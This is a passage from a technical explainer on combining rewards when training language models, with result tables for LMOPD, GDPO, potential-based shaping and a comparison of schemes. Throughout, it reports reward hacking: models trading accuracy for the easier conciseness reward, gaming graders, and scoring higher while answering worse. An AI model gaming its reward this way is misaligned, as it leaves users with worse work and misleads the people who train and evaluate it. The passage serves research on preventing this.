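4. The student shifts its token probabilities toward the specialist's. If this would oppose a higher-priority specialist's correction, the system first removes the opposing part.

A short wrong answer therefore goes to the correctness specialist and gets no reward for being short. The method also avoids one drawback of strict rewards, because the specialist can still correct each token when every solution in a group is wrong.

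Jang and colleagues tested a model with about 30 billion parameters on three sets of competition problems, using one specialist for correctness and reasoning and another for conciseness. Reasoning and conciseness scores run from 0 to 1:

| Method | Correct | Reasoning quality | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 71.1% | 0.719 | 0.785 |
| GDPO, equal weights | 55.9% | 0.640 | 0.886 |
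| GDPO, correctness weighted 25 times as heavily | 70.0% | 0.717 | 0.810 |
| Other rewards paid only for correct answers | 73.4% | 0.739 | 0.799 |
| LMOPD | 74.5% | 0.772 | 0.798 |
| Correctness and reasoning specialist | 74.4% | 0.770 | 0.796 |

With equal weights, GDPO cut the average response from 16,300 tokens to 6,200, but accuracy fell by 15 points. This is another clear example of a model learning the easier reward at the expense of the harder one. LMOPD and the simpler conditional reward both avoided this, and the conditional reward's accuracy was within about a point of LMOPD's. LMOPD had a larger advantage in reasoning quality. Three LMOPD runs scored between 74.1% and 75.1% for correctness, while the other methods had one run each.

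LMOPD protected the important skills in this test, but the student gained little from the second specialist in conciseness, the less important skill. The student's conciseness score was only 0.002 higher than that of the correctness and reasoning specialist.

The trade-off was sharper with four specialists and five ranked objectives. Jang and colleagues report how much of the improvement from the starting model to the best specialist the student kept:

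| Objective, in order of priority | LMOPD | LMOPD without removing conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 90.6% | 54.0% |
| Correct reasoning | 88.6% | 69.5% |
| Checking the answer | −6.8% | −18.4% |
| Efficient reasoning | −2.4% | 4.3% |
| Conciseness | 28.0% | 39.7% |

Negative figures mean the student got worse than the starting model. Removing conflicts helped the top two objectives but reduced the gains in efficiency and conciseness. The percentages can make small changes look large, since the best specialist was only about 4 points more accurate than the starting model. The difference between 54.0% and 90.6% is therefore about 1.5 points of accuracy. Each version had only one run.

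Lower-priority objectives can be undertrained because their specialists rarely teach. If each of five checks passed 70% of the time independently, the first specialist would teach on 30% of solutions and the fifth on only about 7%. Jang and colleagues suggest guaranteeing each specialist a minimum share. An intent reward near the bottom of the order might need such a quota to have any effect on the model.

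### Helper rewards that cancel out

Potential-based shaping, the remedy for agents that go in circles, leaves the best policy unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse: without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of added reward may change the best policy. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is also safe.)

The theorem works because the bonuses cancel over a whole rollout. If later rewards count in full, the bonuses add up to

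Φ(final state) − Φ(starting state)

Every rollout for a prompt starts in the same state, and the potential must be the same wherever a rollout ends, normally zero. If a model gets 0.5 points for finding the function that contains the bug, it must lose those points by the end, so finding the function and then failing earns no more than never finding it. The bonus can still help an algorithm that judges each step separately, because the useful step gets credit right away. GRPO usually gives the whole rollout one score, so the bonus, which has the same total for every rollout, disappears when GRPO subtracts the group average.

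A reward for following the user's wishes in the final result doesn't meet these conditions. If the model gets 1 point for a finished converter that uses no outside library and 0 for one that does, the final potential depends on what the model did. Subtracting the point afterward would cancel the reward for obeying the ban.

Adding an intent reward can leave the best policy unchanged. At p = 0.95, for example, the honest attempt scores higher than gaming when only success is rewarded, and it still scores highest when intent is rewarded too. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterizes all the reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

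### How the schemes compare

The evidence for each scheme comes mostly from analogues, and the experiments differ too much to rank them by their results.

| Scheme | Failure it prevents | Failure it invites | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product or minimum | Earning reward for intent alone, as with needless questions | GRPO may reinforce gaming while honest successes are rare | OpenAI's product of helpfulness and safety made refusals more helpful, but the example responses also changed |
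| Success paid only above an intent threshold | Gaming that the grader catches | Learning may stall, and grader errors can veto good work or approve bad work | Guo and colleagues' double check roughly halved a measured hack rate |
| Intent paid only after success | Meeting the user's limits without doing the task | Gaming becomes harder to beat | Conditional rewards protected accuracy in Liu and colleagues' GDPO runs and in Jang and colleagues' comparison |
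| Rubric criteria that must hold together | Making up for a missed essential with easy extras | Many groups have identical rewards if the rule is too strict | Grouping raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.9 in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, still below the starting model's 54.1 |
| Average constraint with an adjustable penalty | A low average on the constrained term | Individual responses can still be lopsided, and training may be unstable | It beat seven fixed weights in *Safe RLHF*, but not the fixed penalty in Beigi and colleagues' experiment |
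| Priority order | Trading an important objective for a lesser one | Neglect of objectives lower in the order | LMOPD kept about 90% of the gains on its top two objectives and made two others slightly worse |
| Potential-based shaping | Collecting progress bonuses without finishing | It can't enforce a wish that the main reward ignores | Ng, Harada and Russell proved that it leaves the best policy unchanged |
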